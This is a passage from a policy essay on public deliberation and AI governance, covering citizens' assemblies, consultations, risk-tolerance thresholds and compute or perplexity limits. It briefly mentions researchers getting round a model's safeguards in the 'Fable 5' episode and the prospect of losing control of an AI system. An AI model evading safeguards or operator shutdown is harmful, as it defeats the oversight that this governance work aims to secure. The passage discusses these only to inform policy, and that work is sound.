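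*Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* (Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo, 2013) reports on 29 interviews and a 15-person workshop. Participants agreed that the balloon posed no direct environmental danger, but they still found the test contentious. They worried about its purpose and what might follow. One accepted that the trial was safe but objected that "the reason is risky". Some were also troubled by a patent application for the balloon technology that had been filed before the project began and named two of the researchers as inventors.

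The team cancelled the test because nobody had settled how to govern such experiments and because it was unsure about the intellectual property. An ordinary safety review would probably have allowed the test, since the researchers' universities had already approved it on ethical grounds and everyone thought the physical risk was trivial.

SPICE is the best case here for engaging early. The researchers consulted people before the technology existed, and dropped an experiment. But most of the people in the interviews and the workshop were scientists or worked for campaign groups and charities. Other researchers held separate workshops with the public, and it is hard to tell how much those contributed to the decision. The patent might also have stopped the experiment without any engagement. Murphy and colleagues point out that people directly involved in the project had written all the earlier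 critical accounts of it.

The checkpoint also depended on SPICE being open about its purpose. Stilgoe and colleagues compare SPICE with E-PEACE, a project from about the same time that included an outdoor experiment on cloud formation. E-PEACE was clearly relevant to geoengineering but did not use the word, and it avoided some of the attention that SPICE received.

### Seven years at Colmar

Grapevine fanleaf virus often kills vines. Tiny worms called nematodes carry it through the soil, and the chemicals that killed them are now banned. INRA, France's public agricultural research institute, had developed genetically modified roots that might resist the virus. Growers could graft ordinary vines onto these roots, so the grapes would not be modified.

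INRA's first trial, in Champagne, began in 1996. It ended after a satirical newspaper ran an article in 1999 about GM bubbles in champagne and INRA's partners withdrew. INRA wanted to try again at its centre in Colmar, in Alsace, so it held a short consultation in 2001 and set up a local monitoring committee in 2003. The committee included winegrowers, consumers, a nature conservation group, a farmers' union, local politicians, officials and a neighbour of the site. Most of them opposed GM organisms and still did seven years later. Lemaire, Moneyron and Masson (2010) describe these events from INRA's side in *"Interactive Technology Assessment" and Beyond*.

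At the first meeting, a winegrower asked whether a nematode feeding on the modified roots could pick up a gene and spread it. The researcher in charge replied that this was impossible and made no scientific sense. The president of the Colmar centre, who was chairing, overruled him and said the committee would listen to everything and try to design research that could answer its members' questions.

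INRA then buried a fine membrane under the plot to keep the nematodes in. The committee chose a white-leaved grape variety that nobody grows in Alsace, so that visitors would not confuse the trial with local vineyards. It also had the flowers removed from all 1,588 plants, although only 70 had modified roots and none could have produced modified grapes. These choices made it harder for the scientists to build on the results from Champagne. The committee then started new research, including a 2009 programme on resting infected land and controlling the virus with organic methods. Organic winegrowers, who had been among the most reluctant to admit that the disease was a problem, asked to join.

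In September 2009 one man sawed the grafted vines off their roots. The committee voted unanimously to continue, the government gave permission, and INRA grafted new vines onto the surviving roots. In August 2010, 65 activists pulled up the whole plot, and this time INRA could not repair it. Government ministers visited and promised to pay for the research to start again.

The committee changed the research a great deal but could not protect it. Its members had never tried to agree on whether anyone should develop GM vines. INRA had decided to go ahead, and the committee discussed how. A better-designed trial would hardly have satisfied activists who objected to any GM trial. Lemaire and colleagues admit that the process took a lot of money and staff time and may be impossible to repeat elsewhere.

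GM crops were already bitterly controversial in France when the committee first met, so the Colmar case challenges the view that engagement must come before people take sides. But the committee was early in another sense, because it first met before INRA planted the vines in September 2005.

### Consultations and panels on AI

In 2023 and 2024 the governments of Australia, Colombia and the United States asked for public comments on AI policy. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) checked who replied and what the governments did with the replies.

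| Country | Subject | Open for comment | Responses | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Safe and responsible AI | 1 June–4 August 2023 | 510 | Report in January 2024, linking concerns to planned measures |
| Colombia | National AI roadmap | 29 January–6 February 2024 | 73 | Final roadmap six days later, much like the draft |
| United States | AI models with published weights | 20 February–27 March 2024 | 326 | Report in July 2024, with no account of how comments affected it |

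The American total is about one response per million inhabitants. Individuals sent about three-quarters of the responses, but they faced nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most answered only a few. In Colombia, more than half of the respondents were academics. The ministry had released its draft two days before the consultation opened but did not link to it from the announcement, and one person complained of having trouble finding it. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and added relevant points to the roadmap, but the final document did not identify any changes made as a result.

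Australia did better. It also held 11 roundtables and a virtual town hall for 345 people. Its government set up an expert group on AI safeguards, partly because respondents had asked for specialist oversight. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments really changed its policy in response to the comments. That seems slightly harsh on Australia, although the group consisted of experts and lasted only until September 2024.

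These consultations involved very little deliberation, but two other exercises gave people time to learn and talk. Connected by Data, a campaign group, convened the People's Panel on AI, which brought a small group of randomly chosen members of the public to events around the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. In early 2024, the Belgian government, which then held the presidency of the EU Council, invited 60 randomly chosen residents to discuss AI over three weekends. EU negotiators had agreed the main terms of the AI Act the previous December, so that decision was nearly final, though officials still had to work out how to apply the law.

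Recommendations can reach officials informally, so the lack of an obvious decision to inform doesn't make either panel a failure. Neither panel can count for or against early engagement until someone traces what officials did with its recommendations.

### Timing or an open decision?

Leaving those two panels aside, the cases compare as follows.

| Case | Timing | Decision still open | Who was expected to respond | What changed |
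|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | Before the technology existed | One outdoor test | The research team, to its funders | Test postponed, then cancelled |
| Mitochondrial donation | After the research, before treatment | Whether to legalise treatment | The regulator and ministers | Law changed, as most participants wanted |
| Colmar | After people had taken sides, before planting | How to run one trial | INRA | Trial redesigned and new research begun |
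| GM Nation? | After people had taken sides, before commercial growing | Whether to allow certain crops | Ministers | Little that evaluators could trace |
| AI consultation, Australia | After AI was in wide use | What safeguards to adopt | The industry department | A temporary expert group |
| AI consultation, Colombia | After AI was in wide use | The final text of a roadmap | The science ministry | No documented change |
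| AI consultation, United States | After developers had begun publishing weights | What to advise the White House | A government agency | No documented change |

How early the public is involved is, by itself, a poor predictor of how much it influences decisions. The people at Colmar had taken sides long before the committee met, yet they changed decisions more than the participants in most early exercises did. The 1994 conference and NanoJury UK took place early, but officials did almost nothing with their recommendations.

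Whether an exercise was linked to a specific open decision is a better guide to its influence than when it took place. SPICE, Colmar and mitochondrial donation all had such a link, as did the 2008 dialogue on nanotechnology for healthcare, which influenced what a research council funded. The 1994 conference and NanoJury UK had none. Weingart, Joubert and Connoway (2021), in *Public engagement with science*, likewise expect engagement to work better when it involves clearly defined groups and specific problems, but they based this on an analysis of journal articles and policy documents and did not compare what different exercises achieved.

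An open decision seems to help, but three cases show that it is not enough. GM Nation? had an open decision and a public promise from ministers, yet it had little influence. In the other two cases, Colombia was about to finish a document, and the American agency had a presidential order to collect comments and a report to write.

Some of the difference may come from how hard it was to ignore people. The SPICE team could not launch its balloon until it had satisfied its funders. INRA had promised that the committee would discuss the trial plan, and INRA's own centre president chaired the meetings, so he would have had to refuse requests in person. Beckett had to answer awkward questions in Parliament but could carry on with her policy. The American agency could finish its report without explaining what it had done with the comments.

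How much the public asks a decision maker to give up also matters. A decision maker gives up fairly little by cancelling one balloon flight or removing flowers from vines, and the British government gave up nothing by agreeing with a public that supported mitochondrial donation. No government or company in these cases abandoned a large investment because the public objected. A decision to stop training a frontier model, or to build fewer data centres, would be a much harder test of the public's influence.

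There are two reasons to distrust the pattern even where it fits. First, organisations that are ready to listen are more likely to connect an exercise to a real decision. If so, the connection is partly a sign of their willingness, and forcing an unwilling ministry or AI company to make that connection might achieve much less. Second, the well-documented cases are unusually successful. The Colmar account, for example, opened a series of articles whose editors said in *Open Engagement* that they particularly wanted examples whose participants agreed that the outcome had been good.

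Timing still matters because it affects how much is left to decide. The people consulted about SPICE could object to the whole purpose of the research, and the team could still drop the test. By the time the Colmar committee met, INRA had chosen genetic modification, and members who disliked it could influence only the details. Parliament could accept or reject mitochondrial donation, but it could not send scientists back to look for another treatment. Organisers can therefore ask the public larger questions early on, if someone has a decision to make about them.

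## Should the public deliberate on individual models or on lasting rules?

The release of a frontier model looks like the kind of specific, open decision that gave outsiders influence over SPICE and the vines at Colmar. A named company has to decide whether to release the model, but for most models that decision stays open for only a few weeks. One answer is for citizens' assemblies to deliberate on rules for future models instead of on individual models.

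### How long an assembly takes

President Emmanuel Macron announced the French Citizens' Convention for Climate in April 2019, after months of "Yellow Vest" protests against a planned rise in the carbon tax and other measures that the protesters considered unfair to the poor. The government asked 150 people chosen by lot how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), who were among about 30 researchers who sat in on the sessions, describe the convention in *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy*.

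The table follows the convention from its announcement to the resulting law. CESE's *Revoir la dernière session de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2020) gives the date members handed over their report, and CMS's *La loi « Climat & résilience » est publiée* (2021) gives the law's dates. The last column shows how many new Opus models Anthropic would release in the same time at its recent pace of one every 70 days.

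| Date | Step | Days since the announcement | New Opus models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2019 | Macron announces the convention | 0 | 0 |
| 2 July 2019 | The prime minister sets its task | 68 | 0 |
| 4 October 2019 | Members meet for the first time | 162 | 2 |
| 21 June 2020 | Members hand over their report | 423 | 6 |
| 10 February 2021 | The government submits a bill | 657 | 9 |
| 20 July 2021 | Parliament passes the law | 817 | 11 |
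| 24 August 2021 | The official journal publishes the law | 852 | 12 |

CESE, the official advisory council that ran the convention, had expected the whole process to take six months, but a transport strike and then the Covid lockdown interrupted the sessions. Even without these delays, members would have finished in early February 2020, more than nine months after the announcement. That is long enough for four Opus models to be released. More than half of those nine months passed before the members first met, while officials wrote the terms and appointed committees, and recruiters worked through a list of 300,000 phone numbers.

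According to a press kit from the French government (2021), ministers adopted some first measures in July 2020, the month after the report, including a ban on new oil-fired boilers. But the main law took another year.

Smaller exercises are faster. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reviewed more than 280 deliberative processes for the OECD. Of those with known preparation times, about half needed at least 12 weeks before the first meeting, and almost all needed at least five. Recruitment takes three to eight weeks but can run alongside the other preparations. On average, members then met for 3.7 full days spread over 6.6 weeks. An exercise with 12 weeks of preparation and average meetings would therefore take about 130 days, and one with five weeks of preparation about 81. Neither total includes the time officials need to read the recommendations.

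Organisers cannot save much time by holding the meetings closer together. Involve's *What does the standard say?* sets a minimum of 30 hours over four days for a citizens' assembly, with time between meetings for members to reflect. A global process would take far longer. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes the ideal as in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, ending in a global assembly, but expects this to take a few years and doubts that there is time.

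### The argument for lasting rules

A developer decides within weeks whether to release a finished model, but an assembly needs at least a few months to reach a view. An assembly called when the developer announces the model will nearly always reach its verdict on the release too late. If the members instead say how much risk they would accept from such a model, and for what benefit, their answer won't be specific to that model, and officials can apply it to later ones.

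The argument is weaker for models already in use, since developers keep most of them in service for a year or more. A verdict 130 days after the launch of Claude Opus 4.1 would have left almost eight months of service. Even an assembly on the French timetable, if called when OpenAI launched GPT-5, would have reported about ten weeks before that model's retirement date. A late verdict could therefore still get a model withdrawn or restrict its uses, but it could not stop the release, and most customers who wanted the best model would already have switched to a newer one.

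Guidance on deliberation also favours general questions. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reproduce a list from the Kettering Foundation, an American research organisation, of issues unsuited to deliberation, including those that are solely technical, need only a yes or no, or require an immediate response. "Should this company release this model next month?" calls for an immediate yes or no, and much of the evidence is technical. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė also pass on advice to include the trade-off in the question and to match the question to what the decision maker will decide.

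Several questions about AI would have made sense in 2023 and will probably still make sense in 2030:

- How much risk will people accept, and for what benefit? The same risk may be tolerable from a system that finds new medicines and intolerable from one that writes advertisements.
- What must nobody build? People might want to rule out, for instance, any system that its operators cannot switch off.
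- Who bears the harm? When criminals use a model to attack a hospital, the loss could fall on the hospital, the developer or the taxpayer.
- Who decides? A company, a minister, a regulator and a court would each weigh the same evidence differently.
- What may officials do in an emergency? They might be allowed to switch off a model that millions of people use, but only for a fixed time or with a judge's approval.

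Rules also suit an assembly because decisions about them stay open for longer. An assembly of ordinary length fits comfortably between two major versions of a company's safety framework, or into the time it takes to negotiate a law like the EU's AI Act. The assembly still has to give an answer that officials can apply, which the GM Nation? debate failed to do.

### Dividing the work

In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) separates four tasks that people often group together as "AI governance" and would give assemblies a role in three of them.

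An assembly is well placed to say what a society values and how much risk it will accept to get it. These questions are not urgent, so the assembly can work slowly. Experts should diagnose technical incidents, because they can work faster and have the specialised knowledge, and because some of the details would be dangerous to share with a large group. Xiyue claims only that assemblies are badly suited to investigating an incident, not that citizens are unable to understand one.

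In an emergency, officials have to act before an assembly could meet. Xiyue proposes that an assembly decide in advance what officials may do, so that they can act quickly within limits the public has already discussed. Afterwards, an assembly would review whether institutions had acted legitimately.

The Fable 5 episode of June 2026 is a useful test of the scheme. Engineers had to find out how Amazon's researchers had got round the safeguards and whether a new classifier would stop them. No assembly could have helped with that in 18 days. But a year earlier, an assembly could have discussed whether a government may withdraw access to a model based on users' nationality, how long such an order should last without renewal, and what the government owes to customers who lose access overnight. Officials would then have had some guidance from the public when they issued the order, which, as far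 as anyone knows, they did not have. Another assembly could now examine whether the order was justified.

Xiyue cites the French convention as an example of an assembly applying values, but it fits that description only partly. The government had already chosen the 40% target. The members discussed fairness but spent most of their time on how to meet the target, and they produced 149 measures with help from lawyers and technical advisers. This work was much more detailed than stating values, which suggests Xiyue may underestimate what assemblies can do.

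The convention also reviewed the government's response at an extra session in February 2021, and members gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. Giraudet and colleagues noticed that about 20 ballots had zeros for many measures, however closely the government had followed them, and suspected that some members were voting in protest. People who have written proposals are not impartial judges of what became of them, so a review of how officials used their emergency powers would be more convincing if it came from members who had not set the limits on those powers.

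### What general rules leave out

**Agreement on a principle can hide disagreement about cases.** France's Citizens' Convention for Climate approved 43 of its 44 blocks of measures, nearly all of them with between 85% and 100% of the vote. The block that failed would have shortened the working week from 35 hours to 28. A proposal to cut the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 km/h got only 60%, and President Macron then rejected it. Members split once they could picture what they would have to give up, and driving more slowly tomorrow is easy to picture. Specificity alone can't explain the split, since members also backed the compulsory renovation of buildings by 2040 by a wide margin.

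In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) found something similar in Montréal. Residents who rated pictures of real streets agreed more about some visible qualities than about whether a street was inclusive. The two studies had only 12 and 28 participants. Still, few people would say they oppose inclusive streets, and the disagreement appeared when residents had to judge whether a particular street was inclusive.

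General questions may also suit the organisation that asks them, because a company risks much less by asking about fairness in general than by asking about a model it hopes to sell next month. OpenAI once invited proposals for democratic ways of deciding questions such as whether an AI should by default reflect the median person in the world or in the user's country. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* called the invitation "too anodyne". In a talk summarised in DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, Chwalisz complained that AI companies set the agenda for their own exercises and often leave out the key questions.

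*Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) explores citizens' juries as an alternative to experts' lists of principles for AI. An assembly that ended by writing another such list would waste much of what its members contributed.

**People may change their minds once they have lived with the technology.** A rule can outlast the opinions and facts it was based on. The convention's members spent nine months working towards a 40% cut in emissions, but by 2021 the EU had raised its own target for 2030 to 55%, as the think tank cep notes. Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, goes further and argues that AI systems develop so fast that a lasting regulatory regime is close to impossible.

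This objection seems too pessimistic about the questions listed above. The definitions, tests and lists of covered systems in a regulatory regime go out of date quickly, but people's views on who should pay for an attack on a hospital probably change more slowly. Fourie in fact recommends deliberation because the problems are complex and contested, and wants it to start from the benefits people hope for as well as the risks. The objection is a good reason to put an expiry date on a public judgement, but a weaker reason to tie it to a single model.

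**Facts and values are hard to separate.** Chwalisz said in the same talk that experts can tell us what is possible, but that we need public deliberation to determine what is desirable. Xiyue's division rests on much the same distinction, but the diagnosis of Fable 5 already contained a value judgement. Anthropic found that weaker models could write the same exploit. Two people could accept every technical finding and still disagree about the flaw, because someone who counts only the harm a model adds would call it minor, while someone who thinks a developer should answer for whatever its model does would call it serious.

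People also need some idea of what they would have to give up for safety before they can say what risk they would accept. A few days before the final vote, the members of the French convention received only rough estimates, on a scale from low to high, of how much each measure would reduce emissions. Nobody estimated the combined effect, so the members could not know whether their package met the target they had been given.

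An assembly therefore needs experts present when it discusses values, and experts need to state which value judgements they have made in a diagnosis. The case for keeping citizens away from technical matters altogether is weaker. The AI & Democracy Foundation, in *AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't experts make the decisions?* (2026), cites the record of Sciencewise, which helped fund the Nanodialogues, as evidence that randomly chosen groups can decide well on highly technical subjects.

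**Some decisions about individual models are permanent.** A decision to publish a model's weights matters for as long as people keep copies. Delay is also less of a problem, because a developer that waits 130 days for an assembly loses some ground to its rivals but can still publish. Such a release may deserve its own assembly, at least when experts think the model could do great harm. However, developers publish far too many models for the public to consider each one, and a rival may publish an equivalent model while the assembly is meeting. Officials would need a general rule even to choose the few releases that justify an assembly.

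### One question in three forms

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not offer it to the public. It gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before others exploited them. Anthropic attributed the decision to the model's large increase in capabilities. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) relays the company's report that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

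An assembly could have considered that decision in at least three ways.

| Subject | Question for the assembly | How long the answer stays useful | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model | Should Anthropic offer Claude Mythos Preview to everyone? | Until a successor arrives | Anthropic |
| A class of capability | What must a developer do before offering the public a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software? | Until such models are commonplace | Any developer, or a regulator |
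| A level of harm | How much disruption from AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, banks and power supplies is acceptable, and in return for what? | Probably many years | Legislators and regulators, with help from experts |

The question about Mythos Preview is the easiest to understand. Members could hear from a bank that wanted the model to check its software and from a security researcher who feared what thieves would do with it. They would also know who had to act on their answer. But Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public 63 days after the announcement, and had switched it off and brought it back by mid-August, when an assembly that took 130 days would have reported. An assembly on the French timetable would report in June 2027. Members also could not have examined the best evidence in April, because details of unrepaired flaws would have helped attackers.

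A question about the class of capability would also have covered Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic was already thinking in these terms, and Willison quotes its hope of safely deploying "Mythos-class models" later. But it is hard to say which models belong to the class. According to mythos.one, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 sends risky requests to the older Opus 4.8. Whether Fable 5 "can" find serious flaws therefore depends on whether the name refers to the model or the product. An assembly would have to say which it meant, and few members would think of this unless an expert raised it. The class also grows as cheaper models catch up, so a condition that seemed sensible for one exceptional model in April may look excessive once dozens of ordinary models qualify.

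The question about harm avoids these problems of definition. It applies to abilities that nobody has thought of yet, and to attacks that combine several models from different companies. But an engineer cannot use the answer alone to make a decision about a finished model. Somebody first has to do the difficult work of estimating how many extra attacks the model would cause and deciding how much of the acceptable total a single developer may use up. Members may also find it too easy to reply that they would accept almost no disruption, unless the organisers make them say what they would give up to achieve that.

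The class of capability is probably the best single choice of the three for a company or regulator that has to write rules this year. An answer about harm is more useful to legislators, who expect their laws to last longer.

### Models as test cases

An assembly can consider both, using individual models as test cases for a general rule, much as courts develop legal principles by deciding particular disputes. Members would first judge a real decision, such as holding back Mythos Preview. They would then try to state the rule behind their verdict and apply it to a different model, perhaps Fable 5 or an open model such as Kimi K2.7. If they could not accept the result, they would have to change either the rule or their first verdict.

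The models an assembly discusses need not be new, so it doesn't have to keep up with the release cycle. Older models may even be better, because members can learn what happened after the release and organisers can show them flaws that software makers have since repaired. The assembly hands over a rule at the end, so it doesn't matter if every model it discussed has been retired by then.

SPICE gives some support for this approach. A single balloon flight that almost nobody thought dangerous was enough to make people question the purpose of the research. The missing step was to turn that verdict into a general rule for such experiments.

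However, people may not reach a clear judgement even when they have a concrete example. In another part of Mushkani's research, residents compared pictures of public spaces from an ordinary image generator with pictures from a version retrained on local people's preferences. Of 2,100 judgements, 700 favoured the retrained version, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. An assembly may likewise have no firm view of a case that the organisers thought decisive.

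Whoever picks the cases also has a lot of influence. Members who start with Mythos Preview will think about burglars, and members who start with a model that helps doctors read scans will think about patients. Torgersen and Schmidt described this problem with comparisons. Organisers can limit it by including cases that point in different directions and by letting members ask for others. Letting members ask would be a change from common practice, since they had the right to request information or invite speakers in only 35% of processes in the OECD's collection.

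Time also limits how many cases an assembly can consider. If a 30-hour assembly spends ten hours learning the basics and five drafting the rule, it has 15 hours left, enough for three cases at five hours each. Three cases are enough to expose a bad rule but not to show that a rule will work for every future model.

In Mushkani's studies, discussion brought people closer on some criteria but not on others. Mushkani argues that a city should record the remaining disagreements instead of averaging them away. An assembly on AI could likewise publish its votes on the test cases beside the rule. If nine in ten members support a rule but are evenly split on whether it would have kept Fable 5 off the market, legislators need to know about that split before they copy the rule into a statute.

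## How does a public judgement become a threshold, and how long does it last?

British nuclear regulation offers a precedent for turning public views on risk into limits that engineers can check. From January 1983 to March 1985, Sir Frank Layfield, a planning lawyer, held a public inquiry into plans for Sizewell B, a reactor on the Suffolk coast. In his January 1987 report, he argued that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then regulated nuclear safety, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk.

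HSE published its figures for public discussion in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988).

| Yearly risk of death for one person | HSE's judgement |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that a worker should face |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that a member of the public should face from a large industrial plant |
| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable |

An operator had to reduce any risk between the upper limit and the broadly acceptable level as far as was reasonably practicable. HSE also distinguished tolerating a risk from accepting it. People who tolerate a risk put up with it to get some benefit, and trust that somebody is keeping it under control.

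HSE revised the document in 1992, after comments and another inquiry, this time at Hinkley Point. It kept these limits and added a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear stations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the nuclear regulator's 2020 guidance, under which a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is still unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The public limits had therefore lasted at least 32 years.

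The precedent has weaknesses. Officials chose the figures before asking the public for comments. HSE also published them too late to affect the decision on Sizewell B, which ministers had approved in March 1987. And a limit can outlast the reasoning behind it. HSE had pointed out that its limit of 1 in 10,000 a year was about the average person's chance of dying on the road. British road deaths have since fallen by about two-thirds, but the limit has not changed.

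### From a tolerance to an action

A risk tolerance is how much risk of a given harm a society or company is prepared to accept. For example, an assembly might tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that closes most of the country's hospitals for a week. It takes several steps to get from that tolerance to a decision about a particular model.

| Step | In this example | Kind of question |
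|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | A 1 in 10,000 chance a year | Value judgement |
| Estimated risk | How likely the attack is if a given model is available | Mostly technical |
| Capability threshold | The model can break into a well-defended hospital network without human help | Technical, plus a value judgement about the safety margin |
| Test result | The model succeeds in 3 of 20 attempts on a simulated network | Technical, plus a value judgement about how to treat uncertainty |
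| Required action | The developer withholds the model until its safeguards are good enough | Technical, plus a value judgement about the cost of delay |

Even reading a test result involves a choice about values. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a developer can compare a threshold with either the average test result or the upper end of its range of uncertainty. Suppose the threshold is a 20% rise in attackers' success, and a trial finds an average rise of 14%, with a plausible range from 4% to 24%. The model passes if the developer uses the average but fails if it uses the upper end. Statisticians can calculate both numbers, but choosing between them depends on whether people would rather risk delaying a safe model or releasing a dangerous one, and an assembly could decide that without learning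 any statistics.

AI companies mostly start in the middle of the chain, with capability thresholds. They test what a model can do and treat the result as a proxy for its risk. Ziosi and colleagues object that these tests show a harm is possible but leave out much of what makes it likely, such as how many people want to attack hospitals and how well hospitals defend themselves. A threshold that was right when the company wrote it can become too lax if the number of attackers grows, or too strict once hospitals have fixed their software.

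The final step, from a test result to an action, is also weak. In a complete framework, the developer says in advance how good its safeguards must be at each level of danger, and promises to stop if they fall short. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined twelve companies' frameworks and found no measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts may succeed. Outsiders therefore had no published target for judging Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5.

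Some developers avoid stating an absolute level of risk by asking how much a new model adds to the risk that already exists. This is sensible for one release but a poor rule for a long series. If each release is allowed to add 10% to the existing risk, ten releases can raise the total to about 2.6 times its original level without breaking the rule. Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope, especially for models with published weights. A tolerance set as an absolute limit does not rise with each release.

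### Dividing a yearly tolerance between releases

A yearly tolerance covers all developers together, so someone has to divide it among their releases. If five developers each release four models a year, there are 20 releases, and an equal share of a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance is 1 in 200,000 per release. If the developers double their releases to 40, the limit for each model halves to 1 in 400,000, even though the public's tolerance has not changed.

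This arithmetic depends on several assumptions:

- **The risks add up.** For chances this small, adding them is accurate enough. If several models share a flaw, so that the same disaster could come through any of them, adding overstates the total, which errs on the side of safety. But it understates the total if criminals can combine two models to do something that neither could do alone, unless the estimates include such combinations.
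- **Each release uses up its risk once.** In practice a model remains dangerous for as long as people can use it. If developers release 20 models a year and keep each in service for 18 months, 30 will be in use at any time, and each may carry only a 1 in 300,000 chance per year. Models with published weights never leave the total.
- **Every release counts.** Developers often use their newest models internally before anybody else can, and these models can cause harm too.
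- **Equal shares are fair.** A small translation model would get the same allowance as the most capable model in the world. Regulators could instead give more to models with larger benefits, or let developers trade their shares.

Choosing the unit of a limit is also a value judgement. Ziosi and colleagues cite an American aviation standard under which a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per flight-hour. With 100 million flight-hours a year, a failure that only just met the standard would happen about once every ten years. If flight-hours doubled, it would happen about every five years, even though every aircraft still complied. A limit per flight-hour protects each passenger equally well however many people fly, while a yearly national limit caps the total risk to society but makes each developer's allowance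 depend on what its rivals do.

For a disaster that would affect the whole country, the yearly total seems the better choice, because people who never use AI would suffer too. It also lasts longer as a public judgement, because an assembly could set it once and officials could recalculate each model's share of it every year from the number of models in use.

### Can anyone estimate a risk that small?

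Nobody could confirm that the chance of a disaster is below 1 in 200,000 per release by waiting to see what happens. As a rule of thumb, after n releases without a disaster, developers can be 95% confident only that the chance per release is below 3/n. They would therefore need about 600,000 releases without a disaster, which would take 30,000 years at 20 releases a year.

Analysts therefore have to build an estimate from smaller parts. In the nuclear industry, they trace an accident back through the failures that would have to occur and combine their probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues describe early attempts to do the same for AI, including nine models of cyberattacks. Researchers break an attack into steps, estimate how each would go without AI, and then use test results to estimate how much AI would help.

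These estimates can be very wrong. Suppose an attack on hospitals takes four steps, and the estimate for each could be three times too high or too low. If all four errors go the same way, the combined estimate will be wrong by a factor of 81. With a central estimate of 1 in 200,000, the true probability could be anywhere from about 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 16 million. Some risks are even harder to estimate. Ziosi and colleagues note that there are no relevant historical records of people losing control of an AI system, and that harms such as discrimination are hard to express as a number.

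Such loose estimates cannot settle a close case. They can still rule out a model whose most optimistic estimate is 1 in 1,000, and they let outsiders see which step of the argument they disagree with. But officials may treat a very uncertain estimate as precise because it is expressed as a number.

Because of this uncertainty, Raman and colleagues recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds with a wide margin of safety. For models with published weights, which developers cannot recall, they suggest a threshold about halfway to a human expert's ability. The size of the margin again depends on values. A wide margin will hold back some harmless models, and an assembly could say how many it would accept holding back.

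### Compute thresholds and how they age

Legislators have mostly based thresholds on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, rather than on estimates of risk. Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, and it is hard to dispute afterwards.

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Its developer must then test the model for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times as high, at 10²⁶ calculations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

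The European and Californian thresholds mark the point at which officials start to pay attention, not how much risk the public will tolerate. They can become outdated in two ways. First, developers keep finding methods that need less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, a model as capable as one that once took 10²⁵ calculations would need only an eighth as many three years later. That is well below the European threshold, which would then miss some dangerous models. Second, as computing gets cheaper, more developers cross the threshold with models that are no longer exceptional.

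The two laws deal with this differently.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the threshold | The European Commission | The state's Department of Technology |
| When | Whenever technical progress calls for it | Every year, starting by 1 January 2027 |
| Who can change it | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects | The legislature, by passing another law |
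| Models below the threshold | The Commission can add them individually | No power to add them |

The Commission can act without a new statute, but Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend that by another three. The Commission has no deadline for proposing a change. Californian officials have a deadline but can only make recommendations. Europe's power to add individual models is probably the best protection against the threshold becoming outdated. Raman and colleagues list factors for such decisions that include the quality or size of the training data and the number of business users, so an efficient model with a wide reach could still be added.

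### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another proxy, based on how well a model learns to predict text during pretraining, the first stage of training. Perplexity measures this. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss, which is about 2.3 in this example. Lower values of both are better.

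Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers could use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Under his proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would go past a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour to an agreed standard.

One advantage of a perplexity limit is that a developer that finds a more efficient method will cross it sooner, while under a compute limit the developer could build a stronger model and stay within the rules. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who thought perplexity much better than compute alone because so much of developers' progress comes from using computing more efficiently.

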